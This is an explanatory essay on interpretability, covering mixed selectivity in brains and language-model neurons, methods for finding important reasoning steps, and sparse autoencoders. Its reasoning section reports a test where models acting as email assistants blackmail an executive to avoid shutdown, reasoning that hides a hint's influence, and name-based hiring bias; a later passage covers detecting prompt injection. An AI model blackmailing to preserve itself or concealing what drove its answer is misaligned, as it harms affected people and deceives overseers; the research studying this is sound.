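Vaccari and colleagues review similar results from the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps guide movement, decisions and navigation. In one experiment, rats judged the frequency of clicks, flashes or both and then chose between two ports. Neurons rarely responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus, but a linear classifier could easily decode both from the population's activity. In another, monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the gradual accumulation of evidence was visible only in the population's activity. On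 this view, a highly selective neuron, such as the one that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, is a rare extreme in a continuous range of mixtures. Some neurons may also look selective only because an experiment varied too few things.

Other evidence points to more specialised neurons. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area, though more in the prefrontal cortex. Vaccari and colleagues report that separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder in a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements. Within each group, neurons randomly mixed the side of the body with whether the patient was imagining or attempting the movement. So a population can be specialised for one variable and have mixed selectivity for others.

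Nonlinear neurons can also be easy to describe. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* examined mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward, which is another exclusive-or problem. Many of the useful neurons responded to a single type of trial, like the ab neuron in the table above, and a relatively small number of them represented the reward's direction accurately. The 2013 team had ruled out such specialized neurons as the explanation for their own data, where neurons responded to many conditions.

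A readout may not need the whole population either. Panzeri and colleagues cite work on sensory areas in which a small subset of neurons carried essentially all the information in the recorded population. When researchers average over random subsets, information seems to keep growing as they add neurons, but this can be because larger subsets are more likely to include the few informative cells. Sparse activity can still be high-dimensional, and Panzeri and colleagues suggest that combining the two may best balance telling stimuli apart with responding consistently.

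Researchers disagree about whether mixing makes a code more or less vulnerable to noise. The 2013 team argued that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the task, which might explain why the nonlinear part of the response weakened on error trials. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make decoding more reliable, even when the task doesn't require mixing and the decoder isn't linear. Both could be true, because a code might tolerate random variation in firing but still be sensitive to irrelevant changes in the situation.

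### Learning can make a representation simpler

The strongest challenge to the view that high dimensionality is generally desirable is *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded from two macaques, starting with the first session in which the animals encountered an exclusive-or rule. Each trial showed a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two combinations didn't. The animals only had to keep looking at the screen, but they learned to look away early when no reward was coming.

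Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. At first, a linear classifier could decode the colour, the shape and their exclusive-or, and the neurons' preferences were close to a random mixture. By the last stage, colour and shape were harder to decode, while the exclusive-or was as easy to decode as before. The shape's width, which never mattered, also became harder to decode. Colour, shape and width give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The classifier's average accuracy over all 35 splits fell significantly with learning.

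In a second experiment, pink and khaki took on the roles of blue and green. The classifier could identify a colour's role equally well at every stage, but individual neurons responded similarly to the two pairs only after learning. The correlation between neurons' preferences in the two pairs rose from −0.15 to 0.37, and a classifier trained on one pair became better at classifying the other. Reward prediction can't explain this change, because the comparison used activity from before the shape appeared, when the animals couldn't yet predict the reward.

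This seems to contradict the 2013 result, in which trained monkeys' brain activity was high-dimensional, and less so when they made errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training methods may explain the difference, because many earlier studies taught tasks in parts or switched between them in blocks. The 2013 task also required the monkeys to keep track of both objects, their order and the kind of test. In the 2026 task, only the exclusive-or predicted the reward, so the brain could stop representing most other distinctions without any loss.

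The 2026 study also shows that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables researchers list. A neuron that responds only to the exclusive-or of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those two variables, but pure selectivity for whether a reward is coming. Vaccari and colleagues raise the same difficulty with position. Researchers tend to count a neuron that responds to a location as selective, even though a location consists of two coordinates. They would call a neuron mixed if it responded to location and context, so the label depends on what they treat as a single variable.

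### Mixing across neurons and mixing across positions

The counterpart of a brain neuron in a language model is a single number in the vectors at one position, such as one entry of a hidden state. The hidden states after one layer form a table with a row for each position and a column for each entry. Mixed selectivity, where one column responds to several variables, and contextual mixing, where one row holds information from several tokens, can each occur without the other.

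In the earlier example, "the key to the cabinets", entry 1 at the position of "cabinets" might record whether "cabinets" is plural, and entry 2 might record whether the subject is plural, using information that attention copied from "key". Each entry would have one meaning, but the position would hold information from two tokens. In the embedding of "cabinets" before the first layer, each entry may respond to a mixture of number, word class and topic, but the position contains no information from any other word.

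The choice of axes alone can even make entries mixed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a representation can make single neurons respond to several features while the features remain at right angles. If the two numbers in the example are s and t, a rotation can replace them with (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. Both new entries mix the two properties, but adding them and dividing by √2 gives back s exactly. A linear probe does as well as before, and no information has moved between positions.

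Researchers can measure what a neuron responds to because it is the same neuron in every trial. Position 5 holds "cabinets" in one text and "yesterday" in another, so there is no stable set of things it responds to. Positions also have an order, unlike the entries of a hidden state.

Computing a result such as exclusive-or uses both kinds of mixing. Suppose one token supplies a and another supplies b, each either 0 or 1. Through contextual mixing, an attention head whose weights don't depend on a or b can bring them to a third position, but only as a weighted sum, which isn't enough for exclusive-or. A feed-forward unit at that position can then compute max(0, a + b − 1), which equals ab, the nonlinear term that exclusive-or needs.

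The most useful lesson from neuroscience for explaining language models is therefore to read all the entries at a position together. Searching one entry at a time could miss a property that the whole vector represents clearly, just as the neuron-by-neuron analysis missed the kind of test. Neuroscientists use linear classifiers because they approximate what a downstream neuron could read, and linear probes on language models have a similar justification. This justification is weaker for a more complicated probe, which might extract something that no single step of the model could.

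The macaque experiments also suggest testing a probe on data unlike its training data. The colour's role could be decoded equally well early and late in learning, but a classifier trained on one pair of colours worked well on the other pair only late in learning. A probe for a property of text can likewise score well on one kind of text even if it relies on a representation that the model doesn't use everywhere.

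The exclusive-or argument concerns how many distinctions a readout can draw from a set of neurons. A single hidden state already contains thousands of entries, so the argument doesn't show that a group of positions must be a better unit than a single position. Whether an explanation or a monitor should combine several positions depends on how information spreads through a text, which we can't learn from recordings of the prefrontal cortex.

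### How mixed are the neurons of language models?

In language model research, "neuron" usually means a unit inside a feed-forward block. At each position, the neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the hidden state. In 2023, researchers commonly assumed that these neurons were too mixed to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned instead to sparse features, which a second model learns from the activations of the model being studied.

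Results from late 2026 suggest that this assumption was too pessimistic. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative can still count as clean. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

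Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the new audits preliminary. The percentage depends on how many weak activations the count includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That could count as one job or several, and neuroscientists face the same problem of definition with location and context.

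In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons by their effects. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single causal role or one far more important than the others, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is easier than predicting exactly when the neuron fires. When the researchers used descriptions to simulate neurons token by token, they undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing them, and only where activations were strong.

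Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from whether studies look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

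Explanations still need populations of neurons even when the individual neurons are clean. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A complete explanation of one token may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

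The findings may not apply to every kind of coordinate either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in feed-forward neurons. One argument is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, a researcher could find clean neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks and heavily mixed entries in its residual stream.

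Single neurons are useful for detection but usually not the best choice. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the finding in neuroscience that combining neurons can improve a readout, even when some of them are informative alone.

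None of these measurements shows how much a position depends on other tokens. When the "John" neuron responds to a question about the fourth Gospel, the relevant information may have reached the position where it fires from several earlier words. A correct description of the neuron would explain what it adds at that position, but we would still have to trace information across positions to find the words that activated it.

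## Do the steps of written reasoning lie in tokens, sentences or longer spans?

Sentences are often the most convenient unit for describing the steps in a chain of thought. But a single token can sometimes change the answer, and some influences are spread across so many small choices that no single sentence shows a clear effect. Whatever the unit, we can know that a piece of text affected the answer without knowing what the model used it for.

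### One trace, three culprits

Suppose a company asks a model to recommend the cheapest supplier that meets its requirements. Alder and Birch both meet them, and Alder is cheaper. The prompt also mentions in passing that the manager likes Birch, and the model wrongly recommends Birch. To see where the reasoning went wrong, a researcher reruns the model many times from each of several points in its written reasoning and counts how often it recommends Birch. The counts in this example are invented.

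| Last text before the rerun | Runs that recommend Birch |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 40% |
| "Alder is cheaper, but it is a newer firm." | 60% |
| "For a contract this long, reliability should count most." | 90% |
| "Birch has been trading for twenty years." | 95% |
| "So I recommend Birch." | 100% |

The sentence with the largest effect is the one about reliability, which raises the chance that the model recommends Birch by 30 percentage points, but the token with the largest effect is "but" in an earlier sentence. After "Alder is cheaper," the model writes "but" 60 per cent of the time and "so" 40 per cent of the time. Runs with "but" recommend Birch 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for runs with "so". No choice between two words in the reliability sentence makes as much difference, as the increase there builds up over several words.

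An analysis of whole traces compares many runs with and without the remark about the manager. If the model recommends Birch in only 10 per cent of runs without the remark, the remark accounts for most of the errors, even though no sentence in the trace mentions it.

All three findings can be true because they are based on different comparisons: with another next word, with the model's average continuation, or with another prompt. The sentence that announces the recommendation matters least by the first two comparisons because the model was already almost certain to recommend Birch by then.

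### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* for analysing reasoning by sentence, because sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match a step of reasoning, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

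Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. This can miss an early step whose value only shows after a later calculation. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. For each sentence Sᵢ, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence Tᵢ in its place. The counterfactual importance of Sᵢ is

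importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where A is the final answer when the sentence stays and A′ is the final answer when the model replaces it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as the original. The researchers compared meanings using a second model that turns sentences into vectors, and kept only replacements whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median. In the invented trace, if every replacement passed this filter, the sentence about reliability would have an importance of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, and the sentence about Alder being a newer firm would have an importance of about 0.08.

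Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation may make the answer available even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost inevitable. The pattern for counterfactual importance was the same in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

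In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is written as 110 rather than 0110, so the answer is 19. The model first pursued 20, and its chance of eventually reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it started to convert the number to decimal, and that chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this rise, because it had not yet done the conversion.

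### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention weights to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences, mostly ones in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked earlier work.

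Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too (correlation 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads also largely attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling other heads, but only when the researchers disabled a great many. The model normally solved 64 per cent of 32 problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it solved 28 per cent if they were receiver heads and 37 per cent if they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 disabled, it solved 49 and 53 per cent respectively, too close to tell apart.

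To test for causal links, which attention weights can't establish, the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities of later tokens changed. Averaging the changes within each later sentence gives a map of direct links between sentences, similar in purpose to CAGE's graph of tokens. In the problem about binary digits, the map linked the sentence where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 to the one where it noticed a conflict with 19 and the one where it finally explained the conflict.

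The methods agree only weakly. The rank correlation between receiver-head attention and a sentence's effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, averaged 0.22. Blocking and resampling correlated at 0.20 on average across sentence pairs, and at 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects, which blocking tries to exclude. Even so, two methods with a correlation of 0.2 will often pick different sentences. Receiver-head scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace, and blocking puts the model in a situation unlike its training.

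The experiments didn't apply the same three methods to tokens or paragraphs, so they show that sentences are a workable unit but not that sentences are the best one.

### What changes along with the sentence

When a model resamples a sentence, it also rewrites everything that follows, and it may express the missing idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call a sentence resilient if its content keeps reappearing, and they measured resilience by how many times they had to resample before it stopped reappearing. They also calculated a stricter importance score from only the continuations where nothing similar appeared later.

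They applied this to a test scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. They took 20 traces from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the threat mattered more. The ordinary importance score had not separated these categories clearly.

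A reader looking for the cause of the blackmail might well have picked the sentence about survival, because it is the most alarming. Macar and colleagues don't conclude from their result that self-preservation plays no role, since a goal could influence the model without depending on any sentence that states it.

Researchers can also replace a sentence with text of their own. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons for restraint. The off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other traces, changed the blackmail rate only slightly. The on-policy sentences, which the model itself produced at that point, had much larger effects, and some reduced blackmail by up to 100 per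 cent. Off-policy sentences left the surrounding text unaffected in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11 per cent for on-policy sentences.

The wording itself may be part of the reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used linear probes and found signs that models represent their own reasoning differently from a paraphrase with the same meaning. An edit can therefore change both the text's meaning and how familiar the text is to the model, and a weak effect may only mean that the model ignored an unfamiliar insertion.

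Resampling avoids odd insertions but has two weaknesses. The model that compares meanings can score two sentences as almost identical when they differ in one digit, so the filter may discard the replacement that would have changed the answer. Also, when the reasoning model nearly always writes the same thing at some point, few different replacements remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

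### Single tokens that redirect the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for decisive tokens in GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. At every position in an answer, they tried each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from it. In one answer, where the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, it was most likely to settle on the correct name, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia". After that, it almost always answered Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

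The researchers used a statistical test to find abrupt changes like these in answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one change in 63 per cent of answers when the model had to join the last letters of several names, and in 43 per cent of answers to academic multiple-choice questions. The figure was 27 per cent for school maths problems and zero for a coin-flip puzzle. So abrupt changes are common in some tasks, but in most tasks, most answers had none. The search also takes a lot of computation, about a million generated tokens for each answer.

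Entropy is a cheaper guide to where a model might have gone another way. If pⱼ is the probability of token j, the entropy at a position is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20 per cent. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", which begin or connect steps. Low-entropy tokens tended to complete words, code or formulas.

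Wang and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, but updated them only on the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME problems and 11.0 higher on the 2025 problems when trained this way than when trained on all tokens. Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse.

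A particular uncertain token need not decide the answer, even though uncertain choices matter for learning. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities and reach the same result with either. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose one high-entropy position in a Qwen3-1.7B trace for each of 500 maths problems. They then sampled 128 continuations from each candidate token with a probability of at least 1 per cent. On average, the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points in how often they led to a correct answer.

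Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best and worst would differ by about 10 points on average with 128 continuations each. The researchers' probes are better evidence that some differences are real, because a probe can't predict sampling noise. The best probe ranked pairs of candidates whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points with an AUC of 58.7 per cent, where 50 is chance. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest among many combinations of layer and probe size.

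Yang and colleagues also used a probe to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per trace. Accuracy on 100 new problems was 54.5 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent under ordinary sampling (95 per cent confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points). Random choices among the same candidates gave 51.8 per cent. Most uncertain choices in these traces probably matter only a little, and tokens as decisive as "Mia" are exceptions.

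### Stored numbers and the word "wait"

A token can also matter because it holds a result for later use. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to do long multiplication and to find the path with the highest total through a grid of numbers. Multiplication accuracy hardly changed when they kept only the numbers and symbols in the traces.

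Zhu and colleagues then changed single numbers. When the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the product changed from 59451 to 59471, as long multiplication requires. But when it was multiplying 7967 by 1000 and they changed a carry from 0 to 9, the product stayed the same. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason that a change did not affect what followed. The same kind of token can thus be essential in one line and unused in another. They add that it is much harder to tell which tokens store values in ordinary reasoning than in these fixed formats.

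Words such as "wait" attract attention because they seem to mark a change of mind. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured how likely "wait" was at the start of a paragraph in traces from R1-32B, a larger relative of the model in *Thought Anchors*. Its average probability was 15.4 per cent in traces that reached the correct answer and 25.8 per cent in those that didn't. Problem difficulty could explain the difference, since harder problems may cause both more errors and more rechecking.

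The role of "wait" also depends on where it appears. Hwang and colleagues located the point in each trace where the probability of the correct answer rose most. Before that point, "wait" usually introduced a new attempt, and afterwards it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already reached.

Stopping R1-32B from using words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", lowered its average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent. Stopping it from using words associated with right answers, such as "therefore", lowered accuracy only to 80.2 per cent. So the words that appear more often in failed traces seem to be the more useful ones. But in s1.1-32B, trained on only about a thousand reasoning examples, suppressing the words associated with right answers raised accuracy from 70.2 to 74.9 per cent. A list of key words from one model may therefore be misleading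 when applied to another.

### When no single step decides

Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they took one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

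The hint seems to have biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. Each sentence might look reasonable on its own, so Macar and colleagues warn that it may be hard to identify one sentence as the lie.

Some influences on a model's decisions can be detected only by comparing many traces. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates with identical CVs but different names. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces, then compared the traces for names typical of Black women with those for names typical of white men. Differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted for an estimated 77.5 per cent of the names' effect on decisions, averaged over eight CVs, though the result was statistically significant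 for only five of them. A single trace can't show this pattern because almost any sentence in it could also have appeared under another name.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that errors on maths problems can develop gradually or suddenly. When Qwen3-1.7B answered incorrectly in its reasoning mode, its commitment to the wrong answer grew gradually in 59 per cent of traces and jumped in a single step in 24 per cent. Without the reasoning mode, jumps were somewhat more common than gradual growth.

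Sometimes no part of the trace matters much, because the model's answer is nearly fixed before it starts reasoning. Du and colleagues gave 100 moral dilemmas to Qwen3-1.7B, with and without a cue that suggested a verdict. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final verdict in 58 per cent of the traces without the cue, but in only 15 per cent of those with it. This cue acted mostly at once, whereas the professor's hint acted gradually, so a hidden influence doesn't always leave the same pattern in the text.

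### Can a reader spot the important steps?

Du and colleagues define the importance of a step by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the probability that the model reaches the trace's final answer when continuing from text s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the model adds step a. In the invented trace, the sentence about reliability has an advantage of 0.30. Unlike the divergence in *Thought Anchors*, advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards the answer or away from it, and is unaffected by shifts among other answers.

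The researchers treated each paragraph as a step and sampled 50 continuations after every one. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower with the mode on.

Important and unimportant steps can look alike. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote at two points that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps had no effect, but the other exposed a sign error in the coordinates of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from 52 to 94 per cent.

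Du and colleagues tested how well a reader could pick out the consequential steps by asking four language models to rate the steps from the text alone. They also trained versions of the same four models to do this. They scored the ratings with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a rater finds most of the consequential steps with few false alarms. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even a perfect rater would score about 0.5 to 0.6, because the measurements of importance are noisy.

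On problems similar to those used to train the other raters, the best untrained rater scored about a ninth of the estimated maximum. Training helped mainly on traces with wrong answers, where scores were 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct answers. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that the stronger trained raters ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in traces with correct answers.

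The difference may be partly superficial, because the consequential step in an incorrect trace is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Importance is also hard to judge from the text because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the reader can't see. Even a brilliant step has no advantage if the model would have reached the same answer without it. Larger trained raters did little better than small ones, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the text itself. The traces came from small models working mostly on maths, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

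### Importance is not meaning

Even the ranking by importance depends on how importance is defined. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can solve reliably from any point. A line that works out one part of the expression may be logically necessary, but it has zero advantage because the model would have got that part right anyway.

Definitions can disagree just as much for tokens. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) scores each token of a reasoning trace in two ways. Necessity is how much setting the hidden states at that token to zero lowers the probability of the correct answer. Sufficiency is how much adding those hidden states to a run with no reasoning trace raises that probability. In 100 maths solutions, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07, so a token's rank on one measure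 barely predicted its rank on the other.

None of these scores shows what information a step carries for the model. Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are like the saved state of a program rather than a log of what it did. A saved state only has to contain what the next computation needs, and many different computations could have produced it. They imagine a program that computes two Catalan numbers at a time and writes down only the second. Its record would be 1, 5, 42, which is correct but omits half of the results and doesn't show how the program found them.

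On this view, even a sentence may be the wrong unit for a step, because the model continues from all of the text so far. Levy and colleagues add that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might work as a code for something else rather than as a reflection. They offer this as a possibility and don't show that current models do it.

Researchers can test whether a written step has its ordinary meaning by predicting exactly how an edit to it should change the result. The carry that Zhu and colleagues changed passes this test, since the product rose by 20, as the ordinary meaning of the digits implies. The altered Catalan record, in which every number is 10 too high, fails it. If the numbers are taken at face value, changing the 15 to 16 should raise the last number by 22, but it raises it by only 2.

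Ordinary sentences allow some predictions, but rarely such exact ones. If the model really decided that "reliability should count most", it should switch to Alder when the prompt says that Alder is more reliable. If it still recommends Birch, the sentence may have helped produce the answer without describing how the model chose it.

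## Can internal units that span several positions replace single positions?

Internal units that span several positions can only partly replace single positions. They describe the topic and style of a long text more completely, and some detect reasoning that single-position features miss. But single-position features are as good or better at identifying details, detecting brief events and predicting the effects of interventions.

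### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the hidden state xₜ at position t, it computes

fₜ = σ(Wxₜ + b) and x̂ₜ = Dfₜ + c,

where each entry of fₜ is the activation of one feature, σ sets most activations to zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared distance between xₜ and its reconstruction x̂ₜ. An autoencoder might have 16,000 features, with about 20 active at a typical position. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

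The training loss adds up the errors at separate positions and has no term that links them, so shuffling the hidden states from all the training texts into random order would not change it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this is equivalent to assuming that features at different positions are statistically independent. Under that assumption, if a marine biology feature is active at one word, it is no more likely than usual to be active at the next. Using this loss also means assuming that a hidden state needs about as many features early in a text as late in it.

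Hidden states don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 hidden states could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Some of that is expected by chance, since 500 random vectors would explain about 22 per cent in a model such as Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. The number of dimensions needed to describe a hidden state also grew as the text went on.

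An ordinary autoencoder can still learn features that respond to context, because each hidden state already contains context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that after an ordinary feature activates, later hidden states stay aligned with its direction for a while. The alignment lasts longer in coherent documents than across sentences taken from different documents. But the loss doesn't reward the autoencoder for separating this lasting information from details about the current word, and many of its features respond to details like a capitalised "The" at the start of a sentence.

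### Autoencoders that use the order of the text

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20 per cent of the features for high-level content and train them to behave similarly at adjacent tokens. If zₜ holds the activations of these features, the added loss is

−log [exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾))],

where s is cosine similarity and the sum covers the preceding token's features in every text in the batch. (A second term does the same in the other direction.) The loss is low when zₜ resembles its own predecessor more than the others, so the features can't satisfy it by staying constant everywhere.

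The researchers trained the autoencoder on hidden states from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes that used its features identified a passage's subject and source better than probes on ordinary features, and identified parts of speech almost as well. It reconstructed the hidden states about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. So the method mainly improves legibility, by providing features that describe a passage rather than a word. The trained autoencoder still processes each position separately, so the method doesn't create a unit that spans several positions.

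Stronger smoothing loses detail. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, probes in Pythia became 11 points better at identifying the source passage but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. In a text spliced together from unrelated passages, some features also kept firing after their passage ended. The model may still retain the earlier content, but a reader could mistake these features for properties of the current passage.

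The method also requires researchers to decide in advance how many features should change slowly across positions. Luo and colleagues trained their own versions to test it. In Gemma, the high-level features were smoother than the rest, as intended. In Pythia they were less smooth, the reverse of the original result.

Their alternative lets each feature learn how long to last. Feature j has a state

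hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t),

where aⱼ(t) is its activation at the current token and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state from these states. At λ = 0.99, the contribution of a past activation halves every 69 tokens. This unit does span several positions, and the same arithmetic shows how it can hide brief events, because an activation that lasts one token raises the state to only 1 per cent of the level that a sustained activation would reach.

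Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They replayed the agents' records through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders detected injections best at the end of the untrusted text. At later positions, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest 1 per cent of features kept a clearer signal. Changing the slow features also had the largest effect on Gemma's answer when the researchers asked it whether an injection had occurred, though this is evidence about Gemma as a monitor and doesn't show what the attacked agent was using.

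The slow features were harder to explain. In Gemma, automatic descriptions scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. Slow features activated disproportionately at punctuation and conjunctions, which fits the evidence that contextual information accumulates there.

### Separating new content from old

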